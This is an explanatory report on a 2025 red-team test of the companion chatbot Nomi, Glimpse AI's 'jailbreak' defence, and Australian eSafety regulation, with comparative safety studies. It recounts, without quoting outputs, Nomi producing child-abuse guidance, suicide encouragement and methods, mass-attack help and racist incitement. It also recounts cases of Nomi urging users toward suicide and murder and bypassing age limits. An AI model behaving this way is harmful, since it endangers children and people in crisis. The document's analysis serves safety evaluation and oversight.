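# The 2025 test of the companion chatbot Nomi and the call for eSafety to act

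## Nomi, its maker and Australia's online safety regulator

In April 2025 Raffaele Ciriello reported in *AI companion chatbots incite sexual violence, self-harm, terrorism* that Nomi, a chatbot people use as a friend or partner, had produced content on child sexual abuse, suicide, terrorism and racial violence in a single session. Glimpse AI, the American start-up that makes Nomi, called the session a bad-faith jailbreak, meaning that Ciriello had manipulated the chatbot into producing output its makers never intended. The article, which first appeared in The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, called for bans, fines and shutdowns. It also said that eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, had not yet cracked down on any such product.

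### How an AI companion works

An AI companion is a chatbot sold as a friend, partner or confidant rather than as a tool for tasks. Like ChatGPT, it runs on a large language model, a program that has learned to write plausible replies from vast amounts of text, but its users talk to a named character with its own personality. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) describes these characters as highly affirming and sycophantic, and says they draw users into one-sided relationships that resemble real ones. Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, note that people also turn to general-purpose models for emotional support, but companion apps are a separate category because their makers design them for that purpose, with human-like avatars and adjustable traits.

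Ciriello counted more than 100 AI companion services in 2025, with Nomi much smaller than Character.AI and Replika. Few Australian children seem to have used it. eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, published in March 2026, drew on a survey of 1,950 children aged 10 to 17. Of these, 8% had ever used an AI companion and 0.3% had used Nomi. The Nomi figure is rough because it represents only about six children.

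"Nomi" refers both to the app and to each character in it. eSafety's *Nomi.AI*, an entry in the regulator's guide to popular apps, describes how users create a character. The user enters their own name, age and gender, then chooses the character's gender, name and appearance and the type of relationship (friendship, romance, mentoring or custom). Next, they select key traits such as "confident" or "shy", which they cannot change later, and add a backstory. They can also enter the character's preferences and boundaries. Users can then pick a mode, such as role-play or explicit, and chat by text or voice in a web browser or phone app. Characters can send pictures of themselves, join group chats with other Nomis and, if the user allows it, start conversations. When Ciriello tested the app, the free plan included 50 messages a day.

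The user in effect writes part of the character's instructions. Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, made 18 AI friends on six apps, including Nomi, and described the process in *Meet Kevin’s A.I. Friends*, a May 2024 episode of the podcast Hard Fork. He gave some of the characters a shared past, such as a friendship going back to college. When his co-host asked one of them for a story, it invented a camping trip in Yosemite. Such characters go along with the premise they are given, which is much of their appeal. In The Straits Times' *A fake friend* (2025), the writer specified a Nomi that was "deep, intelligent, extroverted, and positive" and found it more like a person than a search engine. When asked for a recipe, it offered to go and look one up.

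Nomi uses several models. Alex Cardinell, the founder of Glimpse AI, told Digital Trends that the company had an in-house model, trained on its own data. The company later told eSafety that in the third quarter of 2025 about 17% of the models behind Nomi were its own, 67% were unmodified commercial models, and 17% were models that members of open-source communities had adapted. Those shares require at least six models, some of which make images or video rather than conversation. Glimpse AI made its own model by fine-tuning an existing one, which means training it further on specialised data, rather than by training one from scratch. The fine-tuning data included its users' past conversations.

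### Glimpse AI and the "unfiltered" policy

Cardinell founded the company in 2023 and funds it without outside investors, according to a profile in The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet. Its registered office is on the Baltimore waterfront, where the reporters found the lights off and nobody there. The Banner counted seven full-time employees, and the company reported the same number to eSafety as of 30 September 2025, adding that none worked solely on trust and safety. The company says more than a million people have tried a Nomi. Ciriello's lower figure of more than 100,000 downloads covers only Google's Play store.

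Cardinell said on Hard Fork that Nomi had no typical user, with men outnumbering women by about 60 to 40 and ages spread almost evenly. Cardinell described people exploring a side of themselves they had told no one about, carers whose friends had grown tired of listening, older people who were divorced, widowed or ill, and others who wanted an interactive novel. Cardinell had no exact figure for usage but said active users spent "multiple hours per day" with the product. The founder's motive is partly personal. Members of Cardinell's extended family died by suicide, and Cardinell told The Banner that this prompted thoughts about how AI might improve mental health.

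Nomi's marketing emphasises its likeness to a person. In 2024 the app's title in Apple's store was "Nomi: AI Companion with a Soul", with the subtitle "Confidant Girlfriend Boyfriend". In a later store listing, the company promises characters "so brimming with personality, they feel alive", a "judgment-free space" to talk, and human-level long-term memory. Ciriello calls the suggestion of humanity in these advertising claims misleading and dangerous. The company describes Nomi as for adults only. Apple's store now rates it 18+, but in April 2025 Google's store rated it for ages 12 and up.

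Glimpse AI also advertised "unfiltered chats". Ciriello quotes the company as saying that Nomi is "built on freedom of expression" and that AI can live up to its potential only if it remains "unfiltered and uncensored". The company had given much the same reason two months earlier, when Eileen Guo asked about a Nomi that had given a user instructions for suicide. It said it did not want "any censorship on our AI's language and thoughts" (Guo, 2025, *An AI chatbot told a user how to kill himself*).

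This is an odd use of the free-speech argument. Freedom of expression ordinarily protects people who have something to express, but the company's phrase attributes the language and thoughts to the software. The argument could instead be about users, who may want to write dark fiction or talk about abuse they have suffered without a program cutting them off. Some of Nomi's customers do value it for that freedom. Ciriello's objection applies to either version: even the First Amendment to the US Constitution has exceptions, including obscenity, threats and incitement to violence.

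A filter checks what users type or what the model produces and blocks some of it. The simplest kind is a list of forbidden words. A more flexible kind is a classifier, a second model that sorts messages into categories. Training or instructing the main model to decline requests is separate from filtering, so an "unfiltered" chatbot may still decline some of them. According to The Banner, the company programs its Nomis to steer talk of violence and crime towards safer topics without breaking character, and by late 2025 it was reporting filters on some of its models.

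A jailbreak is an attempt to make a model produce what its maker meant it to refuse. Red-teaming means deliberately looking for inputs that make a system fail so that the failures can be fixed, and companies do it to their own products before release. The two may involve identical prompts, but they differ in purpose and usually in whether the company has agreed to the testing. The "unfiltered" policy bears on the company's defence because a charge of jailbreaking only makes sense if there was a refusal to get around.

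### Ciriello's earlier research

Ciriello, a senior lecturer in business information systems at the University of Sydney, was already a critic of AI companions before turning to Nomi, and had studied them for some years, chiefly through Replika, one of the oldest. In *Ethical Tensions in Human-AI Companionship*, a paper for the Hawaii International Conference on System Sciences, Ciriello, Hannon and colleagues (2024) treated Replika, which then had over 10 million users, as a possible but controversial remedy for loneliness. They used a "dialectical inquiry", which looks for conflicting demands, and ended with practical guidance on handling them. They were particularly concerned with personification, the habit of treating a program as a person.

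In a 2025 conference paper, Ciriello and Chen argued that users of AI companions swing between connection and alienation because they crave an empathy they partly know to be artificial. Borrowing from Nietzsche, they call this an existential irony. They concluded that regulators "must act now" to keep AI companions from repeating the harms of social media.

That work examines how companionship with a machine affects people over time. It does not test chatbots' safety or measure how often they give dangerous answers. Ciriello also saw benefits, acknowledging in the April article that AI companions can help against loneliness and, with enforceable standards, could enrich people's lives. But Ciriello had reasons besides the test for the call for regulation that accompanied it.

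### What eSafety could do in April 2025

eSafety is the short name both of Australia's eSafety Commissioner, a post that Julie Inman Grant held at the time, and of the Commissioner's office. Its powers come from the Online Safety Act 2021. Two of its instruments matter here, and they do quite different things.

A reporting notice requires a company to explain how it meets the Basic Online Safety Expectations (hereafter the Expectations), the government's published statement of the steps that online services should take to keep Australians safe. eSafety's *Responses to transparency notices* distinguishes periodic notices, which require reports at regular intervals, from non-periodic ones, which require a single report. Companies can face civil penalties for failing to answer either kind, but a company that truthfully replies that it does very little has complied. eSafety can then publish a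 summary of the answers. The Expectations have been in effect since early 2022, so eSafety could already issue notices in April 2025. It gave them to Glimpse AI and three competitors that October. A notice produces only the company's own account, and eSafety ran no technical tests to check the answers from those four companies. By mid-2026, according to eSafety (2026), the office had given 27 non-periodic and eight periodic notices and published eight reports.

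Codes and standards, by contrast, are enforceable rules about conduct. Industry bodies draft the codes at eSafety's request. The Commissioner may reject a draft and write a standard instead. eSafety's *Explanatory Statement* (2024) cites section 145 of the Act as the source of this power. One set of rules covers unlawful material, and another covers age-restricted material, which adults may lawfully see but children should not.

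The rule on unlawful material that covers apps and websites was already in force when Ciriello tested Nomi. Inman Grant signed eSafety's *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Industry Standard* (2024) on 19 June 2024. It was registered on 21 June and took effect six months after the following day, on 22 December 2024, a date also listed by Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. The standard applies to a service wherever its provider is based, but only so far as people in Australia use it. "Class 1A" covers child sexual exploitation material, pro-terror material, and extreme crime and violence material, while "class 1B" covers other crime and violence material and drug-related material. Both classes can include written text and anything an AI system generates.

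The standard has a separate category for generative AI, called "high impact generative AI DIS" (DIS stands for designated internet service). It covers services that let users produce material with a machine learning model and are capable of generating "synthetic high impact material", roughly the kind that Australian classifiers would refuse outright or confine to the most restricted adult categories. A service is exempt if its controls make the risk of such use "immaterial". The eSafety (2024) fact sheet describes the category as services without sufficient controls. It gives apps that "nudify" photographs and pornography generators as examples, and does not mention companion chatbots.

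Whether Nomi belonged in that category in April 2025 would thus have depended on how good its controls were, which Ciriello and the company disputed. The answer also affected timing. A service in the category had specific duties without any prior risk assessment, including having systems to deter and disrupt the generation of child sexual exploitation material. A service outside it would generally have had to assess its own risk as high, moderate or low, and one already operating had up to six months from the start date, until 22 June 2025, to do so. eSafety later applied the category to an unnamed provider. Its *Formal Warning* (2025), dated 2 September, found that the provider's AI services had breached those duties. In its March 2026 report, eSafety stated without qualification that the unlawful-material standards oblige AI companion providers to report child sexual exploitation material.

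No equivalent rule yet covered the suicide content in Ciriello's report. eSafety treats encouragement of suicide and instruction in it as age-restricted material, along with most pornography, and the second set of rules, which covers such material, was still being drafted. When the 2024 standard commenced, eSafety's *New world-first standards set new rules* announced that the industry bodies had more time to submit their drafts. The finished Age-Restricted Material Codes name generative AI services, according to eSafety's guidance, but the first of them did not start until 27 December 2025, and most of the rest started on 9 March 2026. The racial content is harder to classify because material that promotes or incites violence can fall under class 1A or 1B, but the definitions do not mention slurs as such.

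Ciriello's article does not discuss the standard. It says that the Australian government was considering mandatory safety measures for high-risk AI, and that nobody yet knew how those measures would classify companions such as Nomi. The measures were a separate proposal, and uncertainty about them did not suspend the rules on unlawful material, which had been in force for just over three months.

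## How Ciriello tested Nomi and what it produced

Early in 2025, a member of the public emailed Ciriello extensive documentation of harmful content from Nomi. Ciriello judged that it went far beyond what anyone had previously reported. He then tested the chatbot himself with what he calls "common harmful requests", and he writes that he was unprepared for what he found.

Ciriello's article first appeared in The Conversation as *An AI companion chatbot is inciting self-harm, sexual violence and terror attacks* (2025). It most likely came out on 1 April 2025, the date on the OECD's *AI Chatbot Nomi Sparks Harmful Incitement*, an entry in an international database of AI incidents. News Arena India reprinted the article on 2 April. The New Zealand broadcaster TVNZ published a version on 3 April that leaves out the most dangerous details. TVNZ also changed "an AI companion chatbot" in the headline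 to "AI companion chatbots", although Ciriello reports testing only one.

### One character and one conversation

Ciriello used the free plan on Nomi's website. He needed only a false birth date and a throwaway email address to get past the age check. *AI chatbots accused of encouraging teen suicide as experts sound alarm* (McLennan, 2025), written for the Australian youth radio programme triple j hack, quotes his later remark that he "could have been like a 13-year-old for that matter".

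He then created a single character, described it as 16 years old and in a sexual role, and set it to the app's role-play and explicit modes. He posed as a 45-year-old man. The conversation took less than 90 minutes and stayed within the free plan's limit of 50 messages a day, so he had an average of about ten messages for each of the five kinds of harmful content he obtained. He does not report using coded language, technical commands or any other special technique. Any adult customer, or any child who gave a false birth date, could have chosen the same settings.

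The first failure came before the conversation began, when Nomi accepted a sexual character with a stated age of 16. Even a crude filter that checked the description for ages under 18 could have stopped the session there.

### What the chatbot produced, in order

Ciriello began with explicit sexual dialogue, which he calls a common use of AI companions, and the chatbot replied in kind in the voice of a character presented as a child. It also accepted lowering the character's age to eight. Ciriello had set up the sexual part himself, but he says the chatbot introduced the violent and degrading scenarios.

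The chatbot next gave step-by-step advice on abusing a child. Ciriello writes that it "then offered" this advice, which suggests that he had not asked for it. But in a later interview reported by McLennan, his examples of what he had typed include a plain request for ideas on abusing a child. Unless that example comes from another session, the chatbot was responding to his request. The original article also includes an exchange, cut by TVNZ, in which Ciriello wrote that the victim was resisting and the chatbot encouraged further violence.

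He then changed his own role, feigning guilt and suicidal thoughts, and asked for advice. The chatbot's replies encouraged him to end his life, gave instructions, and urged him to see it through. When he said he wanted to take others with him, the replies supported that too and gave practical help for attacking a crowd. The interview again suggests that he asked for some of this help directly. Ciriello gave his material to the police and believes it reached the counter-terrorism unit, but by August 2025 he had received no follow-up.

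The last outputs were racial slurs and calls for violence against immigrants, minorities and political progressives. Ciriello mentions no prompt for these. The chatbot may have produced them unasked, which would make them the clearest case of escalation in the session, or he may have left the prompt out of a short article.

The outputs Ciriello requested and the encouragement Nomi added endanger different people. A chatbot that supplies abuse instructions on request helps someone who already wants to commit abuse, while one that adds its own encouragement may push a person further than they meant to go. The suicide exchange is the best evidence of the second danger. The requests about child abuse and mass killing came from an invented criminal, but a user in real distress might well say that they feel guilty and want to die, and ask what to do. Ciriello acknowledged to triple j hack that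 some chatbots respond to such messages with a helpline number, but by his account Nomi gave him encouragement and a method.

### Whether Nomi is worse than Character.AI and Replika

The next part of the article in The Conversation has the subheading "The worst of the bunch?", and Ciriello in effect answers yes. He writes that even Character.AI and Replika "have some filters and safeguards", whereas Nomi's instructions for harmful acts are "explicit, detailed and inciting". He does not report putting the same requests to either rival, so he is comparing what Nomi produced only with the fact that the others have filters.

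He also cites two real cases. Sewell Setzer III, an American teenager, died by suicide after forming what his mother, Megan Garcia, described as a parasocial (one-sided) relationship with a Character.AI chatbot, according to The Markup's *Kids should avoid AI companion bots under force of law assessment says* (2025). Ciriello dates Setzer's death to October 2024, but that is when the press reported the family's lawsuit. Jaswant Singh Chail exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a Replika chatbot before he broke into Windsor Castle in 2021 intending to kill the Queen, according to The New Republic's *AI chatbots supercharging digital radicalization*.

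Both cases involved the apps that Ciriello goes on to treat as safer than Nomi, so they support his general warning about AI companions much better than they support his ranking. The ranking could still have been right for 2025, because Character.AI added protections for teenagers in response to lawsuits.

Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates media and technology for families, tested those protections in its *AI Risk Assessment* (2025), dated 10 April. Its testers, posing as teenagers, found that Character.AI refused many of their sexual prompts, which supports Ciriello's claim that the app had some filters. But they still obtained sexual content using teenage accounts, and for some of them the protections seemed to disappear in voice mode. They also repeatedly obtained explicit instructions for harmful activities, much as Ciriello had with Nomi. Replika removed its explicit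 features in 2023, as Robb notes in *AI Companions Presentation*. This was its best-known restriction, but it was narrower and had little to do with suicide or violence.

Common Sense Media also tested Nomi and Replika that month. Its *AI Companions Decoded* (2025) concluded that such products pose unacceptable risks to anyone under 18. All three apps received the same rating, so the ratings do not show which is worst.

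The best evidence for Ciriello's ranking came four months later, from a test that gave every app the same scripts. In *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, Clark (2025) posed as three troubled teenagers and asked ten chatbots to endorse two bad ideas from each teenager. According to the paper's tables, Nomi endorsed five of the six, more than any other chatbot. Replika endorsed three, and two Character.AI characters endorsed one and three. No chatbot approved of trying cocaine, so Nomi must have approved of everything else, including a 14-year-old's plan to take a knife to school, which no other chatbot supported. The study is small, with one conversation per script, and its text and tables disagree slightly. The averages in the text imply one fewer endorsement for Nomi and Replika combined.

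That does not make the rivals safe. For *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) ran 960 conversations between simulated suicidal users and six products, including Character.AI and Replika but not Nomi. A language model counted the harmful behaviours in each transcript, using definitions that outside experts had reviewed. It found five or more in 77% of the Replika conversations and in 85% to 93% of those with three Character.AI characters, against 10% for Claude Sonnet 5, a general-purpose model. Any filters the two companion apps had by mid-2026 did not prevent harmful replies in these conversations. Nomi may well have been worse than its rivals in April 2025, but the rivals' having "some filters" is weak evidence of that.

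### What a single session can establish

If Ciriello's account is accurate, his one session is enough to prove that in early 2025 Nomi could produce sexual content involving a child and instructions for suicide and mass violence, and that whatever controls it had did not reliably prevent this. Because the content is so serious, the finding is important even if such output is rare. The result on age is firmer, because a check that relies on the birth date a user types will fail in the same way for everyone who lies, so one trial is almost as informative as many.

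The chatbot's replies vary, even to the same request, because a language model normally picks each word partly at random from a range of likely ones. It can refuse a request one day and answer it the next. *How do Artificial Intelligence chatbots respond to questions from adolescent personas*, a study of chatbots' answers about eating and body weight, calls its own transcripts "snapshot examples" for this reason.

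If a session like Ciriello's goes wrong with probability *p*, the chance of seeing a failure in one attempt is also *p*. At the usual 95% confidence level, a single failure therefore rules out only values of *p* below 5%. It is consistent with both an app that fails in one such session out of twenty and an app that fails every time. Ten failures in ten independent attempts would rule out values below about 74%. Liao and colleagues ran ten conversations for each combination of app, simulated user and stage of crisis.

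The five kinds of harmful content Ciriello obtained came from the same conversation, so they are not five independent failures. A language model bases each reply on the preceding text, so a violent reply becomes more likely once a session is full of violent abuse. The racist content came last, and the article doesn't show whether Nomi would have produced it in a fresh conversation. Ciriello told triple j hack that the chatbot complied "without exception", and he spoke of tests in the plural, but he gave no number of sessions or requests.

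The session also doesn't show what ordinary users encounter. Clark also tested Nomi, asking it to act as a therapist. It opposed self-harm when the fictional teenager raised it explicitly, as did all the other chatbots in the study. It missed the meaning only when a girl spoke of joining her AI friends "in eternity". When Ciriello raised suicide during a sexual and violent role-play, Nomi encouraged it. The two results are compatible if Nomi's behaviour depended heavily on the character and the preceding conversation, or if the app changed between the tests.

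Results for other apps also depend on the script. In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) collected 1,674 exchanges between Replika and simulated users with conditions such as depression and eating disorders. They classed 15.2% of Replika's replies as harmful overall, but 62.5% in the worst type of scenario, so testing only that scenario would have produced a rate about four times as high. They also gave each account a history of 40 harmless exchanges before the risky ones, because companion apps often behave differently with new users. Ciriello's character was new, so his session is weak evidence of how Nomi behaves with someone who has talked to it for months.

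Even Juneja and Lomidze measured only how Replika responds when a conversation turns to a dangerous subject, not how often its users' conversations do so. Estimating that frequency would require a sample of real conversations. Ciriello had no such sample, and his article contains no rate of any kind.

A fair comparison between apps requires the same script for each and, ideally, judges who do not know which app produced which answer. In *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues (2025) put three standard medical emergencies to 25 chatbots, and two paediatricians rated the transcripts without knowing their source. They found 22% of the companions' responses appropriate, against 83% for general assistants. Ciriello designed his test, ran it, judged the results and wrote them up alone. In *Humanising AI could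 lead us to dehumanise ourselves*, Ciriello and Chen (2024) had already called for fines on companies that claim "genuine empathy" for their AI, and for shutting down repeat offenders. This is no reason to think that he misreported what he saw, but masked judges would have removed the worry that his position influenced his judgement.

A transcript could settle some of these questions, above all which outputs Ciriello asked for, but he did not publish one, and The Conversation sent Glimpse AI only a detailed summary. The AI Incident Database's *Nomi Chatbots Reportedly Encouraged Suicide, Sexual Violence, Terrorism, and Hate Speech* mentions transcripts shared with media outlets, but nothing in Ciriello's article supports this, and the entry merges his test with the suicide case that Guo had reported in February. The AI-generated text of the OECD's entry describes the harms as "realized and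 documented", including injury to people, although the only person known to have received these outputs was a researcher playing a part.

Repeating Ciriello's session now would not fill the gap, because it would test a different version of Nomi. Cardinell told triple j hack in August 2025 that Glimpse AI had released a core update since the session. Liao and colleagues also point out that companion apps change their models without public version numbers.

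## Glimpse AI's reply and the evidence on each disputed point

Glimpse AI answered with a four-paragraph statement, which appeared in full beneath Ciriello's article. The company said that all major language models, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, "can be easily jailbroken". If someone did coerce Nomi into writing harmful content, it said, the result did not reflect the model's "intended or typical behavior". The company had asked for the evidence so that it could investigate, and when it was refused, it concluded that Ciriello had made a bad-faith attempt to "manipulate or gaslight" the chatbot. It also said that Nomi was for adults only and had helped many people through trauma, discrimination and mental health problems, and that several users said it had saved lives.

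Glimpse AI argued that the session revealed little about how Nomi responds to people who use it as intended. The company did not deny that Nomi could have produced the outputs, and it acknowledged that every AI model has vulnerabilities.

Glimpse AI had taken a similar line with Guo two months earlier, blaming "malicious users" for trying to get around Nomi's "natural prosocial instincts". It also told Guo that simple word blocks and blanket refusals "have severe consequences of their own". That argument is serious, because someone who confides a suicidal thought and gets a form message may feel rejected by the one listener they trusted. But the company was defending a chatbot that had supplied methods of suicide, and a chatbot can withhold those methods without resorting to a form message.

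### How far users had to steer the chatbot

Ciriello set out to get harmful replies, so in one sense the word "jailbreak" fits. For other users' safety, though, his intention matters less than how much prompting it took to get those replies. A model that gives harmful replies at the first request will also give them to people who are not testing it. Two other men reported similar conversations with Nomi in 2025.

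Al Nowatzki, a 46-year-old podcaster from Minnesota, performs dramatic readings of his conversations with chatbots, which he often pushes into absurd situations. He had talked for five months to a Nomi he had set up as a romantic partner, and had led it into a plot in which a rival shot it dead. He then told it to speak to him from the afterlife. When he said he wanted to be where it was, the chatbot agreed. He made clear that this meant killing himself, and it still agreed and gave methods. When he pressed lightly, it gave more detail and then encouraged him. Harrison Dupré, in *When a Man's AI Girlfriend Encouraged Him to Kill Himself*, pointed out that Nowatzki seems to have brought the violence into the story himself. A defender of Nomi could fairly say that the chatbot was continuing a fictional ghost story.

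Nowatzki wondered about that too, and in early February 2025 he tried again with a new character, this time on the default settings. He talked about despair and suicidal thoughts, and he told Guo that the character recommended suicide methods within six prompts. He had also switched on a feature that lets a Nomi send messages while the user is away, and the next day he found two messages urging him to go through with it.

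This is the strongest evidence against the claim of coercion. A person in real danger could easily have typed what Nowatzki typed, and he typed nothing further to get the last two messages, although they followed from the previous day's conversation. This evidence comes from only one conversation, but Guo also found complaints about suicide dating back to 2023 on Nomi's Discord server, where its users chat. One user described a Nomi that agreed to a suicide pact and backed out only when pressed.

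Samuel McCarthy, an IT professional in Victoria, Australia, steered his chatbot more than Nowatzki did the second time. According to ABC's *'We should kill him'* (2025), a triple j hack report from September, he gave his Nomi an interest in violence and posed as a 15-year-old to see whether the app protected under-age users. He said he hated his father and sometimes wanted to kill him, and the chatbot immediately agreed that they should kill him. After McCarthy told it that this was real life, it gave instructions, dismissed his worry about prison and sent sexual messages, adding that his age did not matter.

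McCarthy had asked for a character with an interest in violence, which may explain the first reply. It does not explain why a stated age of 15 failed to stop the sexual messages. His remark about real life is weaker evidence than it looks, because people also write such lines inside a story and a model cannot reliably tell the difference. In August, Cardinell had told McLennan that earlier reports about Nomi were "likely outdated" after the company's core update. ABC does not give the date of McCarthy's recording, so it may have been made before or after that update.

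All three men raised the dangerous subject first. In their accounts, only Nowatzki's ghost story resembles a trick. Nowatzki calls the chatbot a "'yes-and' machine", after the rule in improvised theatre that performers accept what a partner proposes and add to it.

The company is right that other models can fail too. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a research review, describes a test in which the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as a 13-year-old who was self-harming and received harmful content 44% of the time. But models differ greatly in how easily they can be led to endorse harmful ideas. In Clark's test, ChatGPT and Gemini each endorsed one bad idea, while Nomi endorsed five. Clark did some steering by pressing the chatbots to take a clear position and praising them for being supportive, but he did this with all ten.

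In the test by Brewster and colleagues, the general assistants referred the fictional teenager to a specific source of help in 73% of conversations, while the companions did so in 11%. Brewster and colleagues give no results for individual apps.

Common Sense Media's *Social AI Companions* describes companions that hesitated repeatedly before a sexual role-play involving under-age boys, then went ahead after "very minimal prodding" from testers. The hesitation helps Glimpse AI's case slightly, because it suggests that testers had to get around a refusal in some of these products. The published findings do not identify which products these were.

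Nobody outside Glimpse AI has the data to say whether such replies are typical, and the company may not have it either. It told eSafety that it no longer recorded error rates for some of its safety tools and did not know them for others. It reported that from July to September 2025 it confirmed only two user reports about child sexual exploitation and two about self-harm, worldwide. But people who want such content have no reason to report it, and someone in a suicidal crisis may not think to.

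Two surveys give different figures for how common the problem is among chatbots in general, but their questions also differed. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, another review, cites a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. In eSafety's Australian survey, 3% of children who had used a companion or assistant said it had suggested that something that might hurt them was okay.

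Nowatzki's second test imitated a situation that a companion app should expect, because crises are not rare in conversations where people bring their troubles to a chatbot. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* cites an analysis of 3,200 mental health conversations with an older chatbot, Cleverbot, 37% of which contained crisis messages, including messages about suicide or killing.

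### What safeguards Nomi had

The fullest account of Nomi's safeguards comes from the company's answers to eSafety, which eSafety published in March 2026 without verifying them. The answers cover July to September 2025, several months after Ciriello's session. The table shows the share of Nomi's models on which the company used no tool to check inputs or outputs. eSafety published two contradictory sets of figures for outputs, one in its text and one in the description of its chart.

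| Material | No input check | No output check (text) | No output check (chart) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New child sexual exploitation material | 33% | 50% | 50% |
| Self-harm | 50% | 17% | 83% |
| Pornography | 50% | 33% | 67% |

For self-harm and pornography, the text's figure for models without checks equals the chart's figure for models with them, so someone probably confused the two. If Nomi used six models, the text implies that one had no output check for self-harm, and the chart implies that five had none.

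The chart's figures seem more plausible than the text's. The company checked inputs for child sexual exploitation on more models than for self-harm, and the chart shows the same pattern for outputs. According to the text, the company checked outputs for self-harm on five models but for child sexual exploitation on only three. This is an inference from the pattern, and only eSafety or the company could confirm it.

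The input figures don't have this problem. Half of the models had no input checks for self-harm, including Glimpse AI's own. The company said that language models learn to detect distress in training, and that well-trained models respond to it more intuitively and with more empathy. That may be true in an ordinary sad conversation, but the company's main defence is that all language models are easy to jailbreak. If so, relying on the model alone is a poor plan, and the company had reason to include the separate filters it left out.

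Nomi also did not direct users to help when it detected self-harm in their prompts. The company red-teamed only some of its models, though eSafety accepts that a small firm may lack the staff, skills or budget to test them all. It had no dedicated safety staff and said only that some staff time went on trust and safety. It suspended an account for seven days when a user repeatedly tried to generate child sexual exploitation material, which eSafety did not consider an appropriate response to unlawful material. The company did not say that it reported such material to the police or to the American clearing house for these reports.

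Nomi's terms of service also weaken the claim that Ciriello pushed Nomi outside its "designed intentions and parameters". When eSafety sent its notice in October 2025, the terms referred to unlawful material in general but did not specifically prohibit using Nomi to generate child sexual exploitation material or instructions for suicide.

Glimpse AI said it had adjusted its models' standing instructions to filter out child sexual exploitation more effectively, tested its own model with thousands of volunteers, and held back models that failed its self-harm checks. After September it added a hidden instruction to every Nomi's "Boundaries" section to reject child sexual exploitation and encouragement of self-harm. Such an instruction is easy to add and probably prevents some bad replies, but it relies on the same model following it while the user pushes for the opposite.

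None of this shows directly which safeguards Nomi had in early 2025. The company's talk of updates suggests that it later added safeguards without removing any. If so, when Ciriello tested Nomi, it had the same safeguards the company later described to eSafety, or fewer. One of the reported measures blocked certain keywords and descriptions to prevent users from creating characters who appeared to be minors. Ciriello's character had a stated age of 16, so either the company introduced the block later or the block missed an obvious case.

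Inman Grant has since said that companies' policies and assurances cannot show whether safeguards work, according to Telecompaper's *eSafety Commissioner calls for greater technical scrutiny of online platforms*. She wants regulators to have the power and skill to examine the systems themselves.

### Whether it was fair to withhold the transcript

The Conversation said in an editor's note that it had withheld the transcript "to protect the author's confidentiality and limit legal liability", but did not elaborate. The concern about liability is understandable, since written text can count as child sexual exploitation material in Australia and sending the whole transcript to a company abroad might itself have been an offence. Confidentiality is a weaker reason because Ciriello's name was on the article, although the transcript could have identified the account he used.

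Glimpse AI still had a legitimate complaint. Engineers need the exact prompts and settings to reproduce a failure, and even a detailed summary leaves some of them out. The company also had to answer a serious public accusation without seeing the evidence. A version of the transcript without the sexual passages might have met most of these needs. The company may also have been able to look for the session on its own, since it trained its models on customers' past conversations and the article gave the character's name and description.

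The refusal is not evidence of bad faith, because The Conversation's reasons would apply equally to an honest test. The company had also made little use of direct evidence when Nowatzki offered it. He posted screenshots on the Discord server, where a volunteer moderator took them down as too sensitive and suggested a support ticket. In the ticket he asked for a hard stop whenever a user mentions suicide, or at least a helpline number with each reply. He told Guo that he got no response to that request and was then unable to take part in the Discord chat for a week, with no explanation. Yet the company told Guo that it welcomed such reports "of all kinds".

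McCarthy handled the evidence better by recording his screen and giving the video to triple j hack. Henry Fraser, who lectures in law at Queensland University of Technology, saw the whole transcript, according to RNZ's *AI chatbot hatches murder scheme* (2025). Guo similarly showed Nowatzki's screenshots to Meetali Jain, a lawyer in the Setzer family's case against Character.AI. Jain was hardly neutral, and neither reader tested the app, but both could see what the user had typed and how the chatbot replied. An outside reader could have settled much of the argument over Ciriello's session without anyone publishing it. Glimpse AI did not respond when triple j hack asked about McCarthy's recording.

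### Whether Nomi is for adults only

Cardinell has consistently said that Nomi is only for adults. He told Duffy, in *Kids and teens under 18 shouldn't use AI companion apps*, that the terms of service strictly forbid anyone under 18 to use it. He also supported stronger age checks, provided they kept users fully private and anonymous. That condition rules out showing the company an identity document, though a third party could in principle confirm a user's age without passing on a name.

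Glimpse AI did not reliably enforce its age limit. Ciriello reported that Google Play rated the app for ages 12 and up, which gave parents the opposite impression from the terms of service. In September 2025, the four companies that eSafety questioned, including Glimpse AI, still relied on store ratings, users' own statements of their age, or both. Glimpse AI said that it permanently banned any user it found to be under age, but when McCarthy told his Nomi that he was 15, the conversation continued. Nomi asked Clark to confirm that he was at least 18 when he opened his account, then readily talked to him when he presented himself as a much younger teenager.

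The best estimate of how many Australian children have used Nomi comes from the survey for eSafety's *Talking to machines* (2026), which ran from 2 February to 4 March 2026. It found that 0.3% of children aged 10 to 17 had used the app, or about 7,500 of the roughly 2.5 million children that age in Australia. Because this estimate is based on only about six respondents, the true number could be anywhere between roughly 3,000 and 17,000, even if the sample were perfectly random. Some users may have opened the app only once.

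Nomi is thus a small part of a larger problem. In the same survey, 2% of children, equivalent to about 50,000 nationally, had used a companion app meant for adults. The low figure supports Cardinell's claim that children are not Nomi's market, but it does not make the app safer for children who do get in.

### Whether companions relieve loneliness

Glimpse AI's claim that Nomi has saved lives is compatible with Ciriello's findings, since an app can help one person and endanger another. The claim still matters for regulation, because a ban would remove the benefits along with the harm. The company's evidence is testimony from users, who may well be right about their own lives. But people whom the app harmed, or who gave up on it, are less likely to send testimonials, and nobody can know what the grateful users would have done without it.

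Research on other apps offers some support. The Markup mentions a Stanford School of Education study that backed the claim by Replika and similar companies that companions can relieve loneliness. Common Sense Media considered the study limited because its subjects had used Replika for only a month. That objection is fair, since people may treat a companion as a partner for years. The relief of having someone to talk to is likely to come early, while any drift away from friends would take longer to show.

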